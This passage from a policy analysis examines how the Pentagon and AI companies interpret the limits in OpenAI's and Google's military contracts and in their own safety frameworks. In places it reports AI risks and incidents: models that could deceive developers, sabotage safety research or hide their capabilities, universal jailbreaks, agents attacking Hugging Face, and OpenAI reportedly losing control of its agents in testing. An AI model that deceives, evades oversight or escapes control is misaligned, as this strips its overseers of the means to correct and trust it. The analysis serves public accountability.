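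A general permission comes before all of these limits. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols. The Pentagon decides what its operations require. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, quote Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, who thought the rest of the February text was "not really operative except as window dressing".

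### Six phrases and who interprets them

| Phrase | Plain reading | Narrowest reading | Who would choose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "independently direct" | The model picks targets or steers a weapon without a person deciding on each attack | The model acts with no human involvement at any stage, so a single order at launch takes it outside the ban | Commanders and military lawyers |
| "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Wherever the rules want a person in charge of the weapon | Only where a rule demands "human control" in those words | The Pentagon, which also writes the policy |
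| "unconstrained monitoring" | Watching Americans on a large scale | Watching with no limit whatsoever, so a stated purpose or a supervisor's approval makes it lawful | Pentagon lawyers |
| "as consistent with these authorities" | The ban adds to the laws that the contract lists | The ban covers only what those laws already forbid | Executive-branch lawyers, and the surveillance court on some FISA questions |
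| "intentionally" | Staff know that they are using the system to watch Americans | Watching Americans is the aim of the task | Pentagon lawyers, relying on how staff describe the task |
| "deliberate" | Someone decided to do the tracking | Someone set out to track particular Americans | Pentagon lawyers, relying on how staff describe the task |

The condition about human control may be the weakest part of the text. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not human control, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive never triggers the ban. That is an aggressive reading, and a judge would hesitate to find that the parties wrote a clause with almost no effect. But even if human judgment counts as a kind of control, the Pentagon decides how much is appropriate and can rewrite the directive.

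EFF, a digital-rights group, asked what "unconstrained" monitoring meant, "and according to whom". An OpenAI spokesperson said the clause stopped the Pentagon from analysing Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, replied that a statement with so many modifiers was "not a complete prohibition", according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*.

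There is a decent argument that "intentionally" covers surveillance that the Pentagon foresaw. In 2011 Judge Bates refused to treat the NSA's collection of domestic messages as unintentional, because the agency knew what its equipment was picking up, and a court could take the same approach to the contract. But Bates was interpreting a statute, in a court that supervised the programme. Before any court could interpret the contract, OpenAI would have to discover the surveillance and start a dispute.

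In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, expects the government to be the first and often the only interpreter when a question comes up. She expects any remedy to come months or years later. Press reports suggest these deals are "other transactions", a flexible kind of agreement outside the main federal purchasing rules. If so, OpenAI has only the dispute procedures it negotiated, which it has not published.

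### Did signing freeze the law?

In response to concerns that the government will loosen the rules, OpenAI says that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must therefore keep to today's standards even if those laws and policies change. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, said OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

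The published words mostly don't support this. Only Directive 3000.09 is cited with a date that identifies a version ("dtd 25 January 2023"), and that citation is in the sentence about testing AI before the military deploys it in weapons. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the surveillance paragraph refers to "applicable DoD directives". The years attached to the National Security Act and FISA are parts of their names. If "1978" fixed the version of FISA, the contract would refer to a law thirty years older than Section 702, which nobody can have meant.

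If the Pentagon issued a new version of the directive that required less human judgment, the weapons clause would probably follow it. OpenAI could still argue that the 2023 testing requirements apply. Howard and Versweyveld reject even that argument, because they read the testing sentence as a description of the directive, not a promise. Their reading seems a little harsh, since courts usually assume that a sentence in a contract has some effect.

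Their case law is less decisive than they suggest. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple lost the free lifetime rail passes they had received as compensation for injuries, because Congress had later banned free passes. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to obey "all applicable" statutes, which the Supreme Court took to include later ones. Both cases show that a contract can't protect anyone from a new prohibition. OpenAI's worry is instead that a rule will become more permissive, and neither case stops a customer from promising to follow an older, stricter standard. In *Winstar*, the government was liable for breaking its promises, although the new law still applied.

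The parties could therefore have tried to freeze the standard with what lawyers call a "freezing clause". Howard and Versweyveld point out that the published text contains none, and they doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government. That concern is fair, but a promise to follow a standard written out in the contract would be easier to defend than a promise that the law will never change.

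The question could matter soon, because the update to Directive 3000.09 that President Trump ordered is overdue, and no new version has been published. If the Pentagon has issued one privately, it and OpenAI may already disagree about which version governs the weapons clause.

### What the March amendment added

The February text limited only the monitoring of "private information". The DIA, which buys data without a warrant, could easily have argued that records sold openly are not private. OpenAI's staff gave conflicting answers about purchased data. Boaz Barak, a researcher there, said the agreement did not permit the analysis of bulk data from brokers. Mulligan said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this, although the DIA had told Congress in 2021 that it bought location data. She also conceded, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets".

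Axios' *Scoop* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then asked Emil Michael at the Pentagon to rework the text. The first new sentence bans intentional domestic surveillance. The second begins "For the avoidance of doubt" and states that the department understands the ban to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through the "procurement or use" of "personal or identifiable" data from commercial sellers. The parties had not formally signed this language when Axios reported it.

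The amendment was a real improvement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought that if the Pentagon applied it in good faith it would go beyond current law, which lets intelligence agencies analyse purchased data on Americans. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) He then imagined an "evil" Pentagon general counsel looking for a way round it, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. This lawyer had three arguments:

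- FISA uses "surveillance" for intercepting communications, and the contract cites FISA, so analysing purchased records is not surveillance.
- "Tracking" and "monitoring" imply persistence, so a single search for people who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York is neither.
- The words "the Department understands" must mean something different from "this limitation prohibits".

The first argument conflicts with the sentence's wording, which lists the use of purchased information as one way of doing the forbidden things. If analysing purchased data could never count, those words would have no effect, and courts try to avoid such readings. The argument about persistence is stronger because it leaves the words some effect, and a single search can do a lot of harm. The third argument seems weak, since a party that has written down its understanding of a limit would struggle to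 disown it later.

It is puzzling that the Pentagon agreed to this, because its talks with Anthropic had reportedly failed three days earlier over purchased data. Transformer cites a New York Times report that Anthropic would have let the NSA use Claude on classified material gathered under FISA, but wanted a binding promise about commercial data. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas".

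A better explanation, from Tillipman, is that Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep the power to enforce its limits, whereas OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the government interprets. This fits the published text, although personal hostility may also have played a part.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The company has not published any such clause. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Carson said he did not believe the contract contained one, because the clause would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work during the war with Iran. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

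If the exclusion is real, it may protect Americans more than anything else in the amendment, because it would keep the models away from the agencies with the most intercepted data. But Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, or when an intelligence agency asks another military office to run a search for it. Other parts of the military also buy data, including Special Operations Command, which is a combatant command, not an intelligence agency.

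### Protesters, foreign messages and scattered tanks

Suppose a military command is supporting a deployment of troops in an American city. It buys a month of phone location data and asks an OpenAI model which phones were outside the courthouse during a protest, and who probably owns them.

Under the February text, a lawyer could easily have approved this search by arguing that data on sale isn't "private" and that a search limited to one place and one day isn't "unconstrained". The March text should prevent it, because staff set out to identify Americans with exactly the kind of data that the amendment mentions. The lawyer could reply that the dataset contains no names and is therefore not "identifiable", but that argument is weak because the model's task is to identify people. The claim that one search isn't "tracking" is stronger, at least unless the command repeats the search after another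 protest. The lawyer might also say that the aim was to protect the troops, and that identifying protesters was incidental. The better reading of the clause forbids the search, but the command's own lawyers would be the first to apply the clause.

A foreign-intelligence search is a harder case. In the example of the supplier in Istanbul and the customer in Ohio, a military office might lawfully hold some of the supplier's intercepted emails. If an analyst asks the model what the supplier has discussed this month, the summary could include what the customer wrote to him. The government would call the customer's inclusion incidental, and the search probably complies with both versions of the contract, even on a fairly ordinary reading of "intentionally", because the analyst was interested in the supplier.

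The analyst then asks what the customer has been writing. The government has long maintained, as Laperruque explains, that only collecting messages is surveillance and searching them afterwards is not, though most people would call this search deliberate monitoring of an American. The amendment expressly covers the "use" of purchased information but doesn't mention the use of intercepted messages. Because the word "including" precedes the reference to purchased data, a court could treat such data as just one example. A Pentagon lawyer would answer that the drafters knew how to cover "use" and did so only for purchased data. Tillipman suggests that a contract could close this gap by defining "domestic surveillance" to include foreseeable incidental results, or by requiring special handling for such results.

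In the third case, a commander approves an attack on a formation of enemy tanks, and a model in a data centre selects which tank a swarm of drones hits first. Under Directive 3000.09, the drones are semi-autonomous as long as the formation counts as a specific target group, so the clause on "autonomous weapons" doesn't apply. The model isn't acting "independently" on the narrow reading either, because a person approved the group.

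If the tanks scatter and the model starts searching for them one by one, the drones have probably become autonomous weapons. Even then, the contract forbids the model's role only if some rule requires human control at that point, and the directive lets senior officials approve weapons that choose their own targets. So the published clause would forbid using the model only where the directive already did. OpenAI's announcement promised that nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, so someone who had read it would expect the company to refuse this use.

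### Cloud servers, filters and cleared staff

Besides the wording, OpenAI points to three arrangements that it says make its red lines more enforceable than Anthropic's: the Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud, OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack" (the filters, monitoring and other safeguards around a model), and employees with security clearances are "in the loop". This is the best part of its case, because a filter can block a request rather than leaving the company to complain after a contract is violated. Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's control of its systems may restrict the Pentagon more than the wording that Anthropic wanted.

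Running a model only in the cloud keeps it on servers where OpenAI's filters can work, and out of drones that must fly without a radio link, but it doesn't detect anything by itself. OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons, because that would require "edge" deployment, which means running the model on the weapon itself. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog, replies that an AI in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. That is correct wherever the radio link works, and the attack on the tanks requires only a working link. Enemies do jam radio links, though, so the restriction has some value.

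OpenAI says it can run and update classifiers, which are programs that sort prompts or answers by type, and use them to "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. A classifier could probably catch a request to name the people at a protest. It would do worse if staff split the job into steps, first asking where each phone spends the night and later matching those places to a list of addresses, without mentioning a protest.

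In the other two cases, the filter would lack necessary information. The Ohio customer's name might be visible to it, but not whether the analyst had lawful grounds to ask about him. It could detect that someone was ranking tanks, but not whether an officer had approved them or whether they were still the same tanks. Users can also bypass safeguards. Transformer cites researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, who reported in 2025 that they could find "universal jailbreaks", techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards, for every system.

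Cleared engineers could fill some of these gaps by asking where a dataset came from or why a command wants it. The amendment that The Intercept obtained allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components", so some may be close to operations. But their job is to help the military use the system, and the department has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. An engineer who saw something wrong could not freely describe classified work to managers without clearances, even if those managers had to decide whether to end the contract.

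The published text also does not settle whether OpenAI may block a lawful use. Tillipman asks whether the safety stack or the "all lawful purposes" clause would prevail. Hegseth's January memorandum told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests that the Pentagon would want the clause to prevail.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that a document the government released in September asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI's account may well be right, since agencies do sometimes release the wrong file, but even then the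 Pentagon had asked for a model that rarely refused.

Altman has been fairly open about the limits of OpenAI's power. He told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That hope is riskier after the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, in which the majority counted Claude's trained-in restrictions against Anthropic. If OpenAI's filters blocked operations that the Pentagon considered lawful, the Pentagon could try to label OpenAI a supply-chain risk on similar grounds.

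OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms, but ending it would not undo the use OpenAI objected to. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

### Google, xAI and the agreements of May 2026

Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon in April. The public knows its wording only through press reports, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* attributes some of it to an anonymous source who spoke to The Information. The deal allows use for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web reports a further clause, under which, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control", the system "should not" be used for autonomous weapons, which here includes selecting targets, or for mass surveillance at home.

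The "should not" in Google's clause is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment. The human oversight wording also seems to apply to both uses, so the Pentagon could argue that mass surveillance of Americans is acceptable with appropriate oversight. Google's clause has one advantage, which is that it mentions target selection and OpenAI's doesn't. Under Google's clause, it would at least be questionable whether the use in the scattered tanks example was allowed.

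Google also gave up the protection that OpenAI depends on most. Tom's Hardware reports that Google must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and has no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google had avoided relying on the Pentagon's reading of a clause in February, when it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It withdrew after an internal ethics review, though it officially blamed a lack of "resourcing".

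Elon Musk's company xAI agreed in February to put its Grok models on classified networks, but its terms are not public. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said xAI and OpenAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected. He said this before OpenAI amended its agreement in March, and nobody has shown that xAI received the same additions. Altman, whose company competes with xAI, told his employees he assumed that xAI would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

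On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. The companies were SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress almost no other details of the terms. She requested the full contracts and asked whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February.

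An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines. The documents the outlet had received about Google and xAI contained no section on system oversight, but this proves little because the government had not yet released those companies' classified-network contracts.

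## How AI companies read their own safety commitments

AI companies have set limits on themselves as well as on the Pentagon as a customer. The limits on themselves are mostly in published safety frameworks. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as helping amateurs build biological weapons, and lists the safeguards the company will adopt before it releases a model with those capabilities. The company writes the framework, tests its own models and decides what the results mean.

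A company that finds a safety commitment inconvenient can openly amend it or quietly reinterpret it. Outsiders can compare an amended text with the old one, but they may learn of a reinterpretation only when someone asks why the company didn't do what it seemed to have promised.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" release

Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, often called the Seoul commitments, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government safety institutes had helped with testing. Companies usually publish this information in a "model card" or "system card".

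On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free, but published nothing about safety tests. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported critics' view that Google had broken both the Seoul promise and an earlier one to the Biden administration.

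Google and its critics disagreed about when a model counts as deployed. Google held that a full report was not due until the finished version came out, while the critics thought it was due as soon as the public could use the model. Google's position is partly reasonable, because companies release early versions to find faults, and a report on an unfinished model may soon be out of date. But a model that can help someone write malware can do so from its first day of public use, whatever the company calls the release. Google was also advertising the model as its most capable yet. Because Google chose the label, it could have delayed the report for as long as it called the model experimental.

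Google later published a six-page model card and promised a more detailed technical report with the final version. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card's safety information "meager".

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay a "failure to honour" the commitments. They asked Google for a specific timeline for future safety reports, which suggests that the commitments had not set one. Google told TIME that it was "fulfilling" the commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model. Google was defending its testing, but the lawmakers had complained about how late it published the results.

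The commitments did not change, but Google interpreted them as not yet fully applying. Because they were voluntary, no court or regulator could decide which reading was correct. The delay probably did little harm, but other signatories could use the same label.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rate how dangerous a model could be in areas such as cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the company will not release a model rated "high" without first putting safeguards in place. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and gave it the company's first "high" rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company wasn't certain the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

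OpenAI added safeguards against human hackers, including monitoring and identity checks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI had already answered in a note in the system card, saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring such safeguards for internal use of every model rated high for cybersecurity. According to the note, OpenAI had meant to require them only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

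The condition makes sense as safety policy, since a model that hacks well but soon loses track of a plan probably can't escape or carry out long-term sabotage. But without the condition, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had followed its framework. In the same document, it conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's activity only afterwards, would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

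OpenAI also decided whether the model met the condition, and it admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. The evidence was mixed:

- In OpenAI's own hacking exercises, the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- US government testers saw it keep making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours.
- Irregular, an outside security lab, found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

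OpenAI could not rule out that the model had high hacking ability, so it assumed the model did. It also lacked a reliable way to rule out long-range autonomy, but it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement that the model didn't have it. Assuming the model had this autonomy would have required safeguards that OpenAI had not finished building.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, who had read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not "look ambiguous" to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That seems right, because OpenAI noticed the problem in time to write a note about it and presumably could have amended the framework first. Instead it reinterpreted the existing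 text and promised clearer wording in later versions. To its credit, it published the new interpretation along with the model, so critics could challenge it within days.

### What SB 53 changes

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gave the argument legal consequences. In *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps*, Hirst and Hossain call it the first US law to regulate the developers of the most advanced models. It requires major AI companies to publish frameworks for preventing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The companies must follow those frameworks and may not make misleading statements about whether they do. Penalties could run into millions of dollars.

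OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Under SB 53, a company no longer has the only say in what its framework means, because the state can argue for a different reading in court. But the company still writes the framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's demands as very low, since a company adopts a plan of its choice and communicates honestly about it, "changing it as needed". The law may even encourage vaguer frameworks, because the state can more easily prove that a company broke a precise promise. A company can also set out how it meets its legal obligations in a separate document. Anthropic does this partly through a "Frontier Compliance Framework", so its better-known safety policy may not be the text that California would enforce.

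A similar dispute arose in July 2026, after agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Fortune (2026), Calvin and Johnston said that, on their reading of the framework, the model seemed to have reached "critical", the level above "high". At that level, OpenAI must have certain safeguards before it continues development.

California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about how securely it tested its models, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The title page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. A court may therefore have to decide what some of OpenAI's safety assurances meant without ruling on the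 disputed sentence in its framework. The attack involved different models, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

### Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders"

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. The third level includes the ASL-3 Security Standard, which concerns the theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

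On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote about which thieves the standard has to stop. Anthropic describes this as "a minor revision" in its public change log. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new footnote excludes all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a "sophisticated" insider as one who has continuing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. An engineer who knows nothing about espionage therefore counts as sophisticated if their job involves those systems. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the people the standard protects against, and only the footnote shows how broad the exclusion of sophisticated insiders is.

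| Who tries to steal the weights | Before 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee without access to the systems | Covered | Covered |
| An engineer with access, acting alone | Apparently covered | Not covered |
| An engineer with access, working for a foreign state | Not covered if "highly sophisticated" | Not covered |
| An executive at a cloud company that hosts the weights | Apparently covered | Disputed |

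About a week later, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to a new model. The timing led critics to suspect that it could not have met the old standard, though no public evidence settles the question. If Anthropic had fallen short, its policy would have required temporary measures that gave the same assurance or, if those were impossible, the deletion of the weights. After the amendment, it only had to meet the lower standard. Anthropic promised in *Activating ASL-3 protections* to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

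This was a fairly open amendment, because Anthropic published a copy with the changes marked. But "minor" was a poor description, because the people with access to the weights are best placed to steal them.

The new footnote then led to a dispute about reinterpreting the policy. Habryka pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) that the policy promises strong protection against "corporate espionage teams". Google, Microsoft and Amazon host Anthropic's models in their data centres, and he argued that an espionage team at one of them could reach the machines if a senior executive approved. He put the chance that any of the three would consider this worth the risk within a year at only about 6 per cent, but Anthropic's promise made no exception for unlikely attackers.

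Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments. He later told Habryka that the May amendment dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy, because he took "insider" to include people at other companies with authorised access. He cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency.

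Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic. He estimated that the broader reading would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

The text better supports Habryka's reading. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and a separate clause requires Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment will meet the standard. However, Karnofsky's reading is normal among security specialists, and he does not seem to have been looking for an excuse. He acknowledged that he had been thinking of access to the weights themselves and that, even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the footnote referred to "systems". He said he would push for clearer wording. In the meantime the company's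 reading would prevail, because the policy assigned "judgment calls on policy interpretation" to an Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer.

### The pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind.

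Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It must also publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

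Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had acted slowly, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company to implement, citing a RAND report's assessment that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

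The company also considered defining the next two safety levels, which it had left largely blank, "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve". It decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy and rewrote the policy instead. That was more honest, because everyone could see that the company had dropped the pledge.

It was still a large retreat. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's best answer is that it had hoped governments would by now require the same of every company, and that if it stopped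 alone, less careful companies would determine the pace of AI development.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that the change came on the day Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. The Pentagon was objecting to different limits, so the timing may be a coincidence. The article also quotes Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models. Painter liked the new emphasis on transparency but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which many small changes add up to serious danger.

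In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safety level above ASL-3, including "warning sign evaluations", before it trained models that needed ASL-3 safeguards. It later dropped this commitment. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found that the main version history did not mention the removal, though a linked document with marked changes did. Anthropic replied that its policy set capability thresholds for that level, but the policy did not include the detailed evaluations.

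### Vague promises and early ones

According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, says that no leading AI company has a coherent policy on military use, and that the companies keep their terms vague so that their leaders stay free to decide. OpenAI banned military use completely when she joined in 2021, but by 2024 it had replaced the ban with deliberately unspecific language. She also argues that OpenAI's promise not to let its models "direct" autonomous weapons would still allow a model to be part of such a weapon, provided it didn't make the final decision.

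Shoker worked at OpenAI for years, so her account of that company is credible, but she had less chance to observe the motives of its competitors. Her explanation also fits Anthropic's safety policy less well, because precise promises caused much of the trouble there. Karnofsky concluded from the argument over insiders that so much detail was probably a mistake, since nobody could be confident in advance which measures would matter most.

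The companies generally reply that they wrote their first commitments before they knew enough. Anthropic drafted its policy in 2023, when language models were mostly chatbots, and has always called it a living document. OpenAI says it is still developing ways to measure autonomy. This is a good reason to revise a framework regularly, but it is less convincing when the revision comes just as the old wording would have forced the company to do something difficult, as with OpenAI's note and perhaps Anthropic's footnote.

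The companies have sometimes chosen the harder course. OpenAI applied its "high" rating without proof that the model warranted it. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its own lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days late. But it also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fourth revision since February. In April the company clarified a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, after readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer either to researchers' productivity or to overall progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic chose overall progress, which is probably harder to double because it also depends on computing power. Later that month it tightened the policy by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body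 that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Because of these revisions, anyone who accuses the company of breaking its policy must first work out which version applied at the time.

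## What the cases share and where they differ

A company that writes its own safety policy is in quite a different position from an intelligence agency that works under a statute, but in both, the people bound by a limit are usually the first to decide what it means. The table compares how they interpreted their limits and whether anything corrected those interpretations.

| Term | Who decided its meaning in practice | Move | Could outsiders see it? | What corrected it |
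|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Collected" (1982 intelligence rules) | Defense Department and NSA lawyers | Shifted the moment at which an act counts | The definition, but rarely its effects | A new manual in 2016, after leaks and a statute; the NSA followed in 2021 |
| "Target" (Section 702) | NSA and Justice Department lawyers, under a secret court | Made intent the test | Partly, after leaks | Congress banned "about" collection in 2024; incidental collection continues |
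| "Query" (Section 702) | The FBI, then the Justice Department | Used a tool that staff did not count as a search | Not at first | The FBI switched the tool off, but reportedly used a similar one later |
| "Relevant" (phone records) | Executive-branch lawyers and a secret court | Stretched a permission to cover everything | Not until 2013 | An appeals court and Congress in 2015 |
| "Bulk" (PPD-28) | The White House and the agencies | Defined the term narrowly | The definition, but not its use | Nothing; the 2022 order kept the same test |
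| "Mass surveillance" (Britain) | The government, with support from official reviews | Defined the term narrowly | Yes, after leaks | A European court that judged each stage of interception |
| Purchased data | The agencies' lawyers | Used a route the law does not cover | Partly | Nothing |
| "Autonomous" (British doctrine) | The Ministry of Defence | Defined the term so that no weapon fitted | Yes | The ministry dropped the definition but did not replace it |
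| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The Pentagon | Chose a flexible standard where campaigners wanted a strict one | The text, but not decisions under it | Nothing |
| "All lawful uses" (Anthropic talks) | The Pentagon's lawyers, at least at first | Tied the limit to rules the government can change | The demand, but not the drafts | Nothing; the courts left the meaning open |
| OpenAI's contract limits | The Pentagon's lawyers, at least at first | Tied limits to Pentagon policy and made intent the test | Only in published excerpts | A March amendment on surveillance, but none on weapons |
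| "Experimental" (Google) | Google | Shifted the moment at which a duty begins | Yes | Google published a model card later |
| "In conjunction with" (OpenAI's framework) | OpenAI | Added a condition | Yes | Nothing so far; OpenAI promised clearer wording |
| "Insiders" (Anthropic's policy) | Anthropic | Widened an exclusion | Yes | Nothing |

Publicity had limited effect. Outsiders learned of the companies' readings fairly quickly, and Google eventually published its model card, but critics could not make OpenAI or Anthropic adopt a different reading. The government kept its reading of "relevant" secret for years, yet had to end the programme once an appeals court and Congress had acted. Outsiders must know about a reading to object to it, but someone must also have the power to overrule it. Nobody has that power over a voluntary framework, except perhaps a court in California under SB 53.

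Even a court's correction may not last. Deacon and Litman (2026) argue in *Legalistic Noncompliance* that the second Trump administration uses legal language to claim that it is obeying court orders when it isn't. If they are right, officials can reinterpret a court's order as well as the original limit.

### Six recurring moves

- Shifting the moment at which an act counts. The Defense Department could hold a message for years before it had "collected" it.
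- Making intent the test. The NSA may receive an American's emails as long as it is aiming at someone else.
- Defining the forbidden thing so narrowly that nothing fits. No machine in 2017 understood a commander's intent, so Britain had no "autonomous" weapons.
- Swapping a strict standard for a flexible one. Anthropic did this openly when it replaced its pledge to pause with public goals.
- Tying the limit to rules the constrained party can change. OpenAI's weapons clause depends on Pentagon policy.
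- Using a route the term does not cover. Agencies buy location records that they might need a warrant to demand.

Unlike the terms that were defined narrowly, "relevant" gave the government a power instead of forbidding an act, so the government gained by reading it broadly. The Pentagon read "supply chain risk" broadly in the same way.

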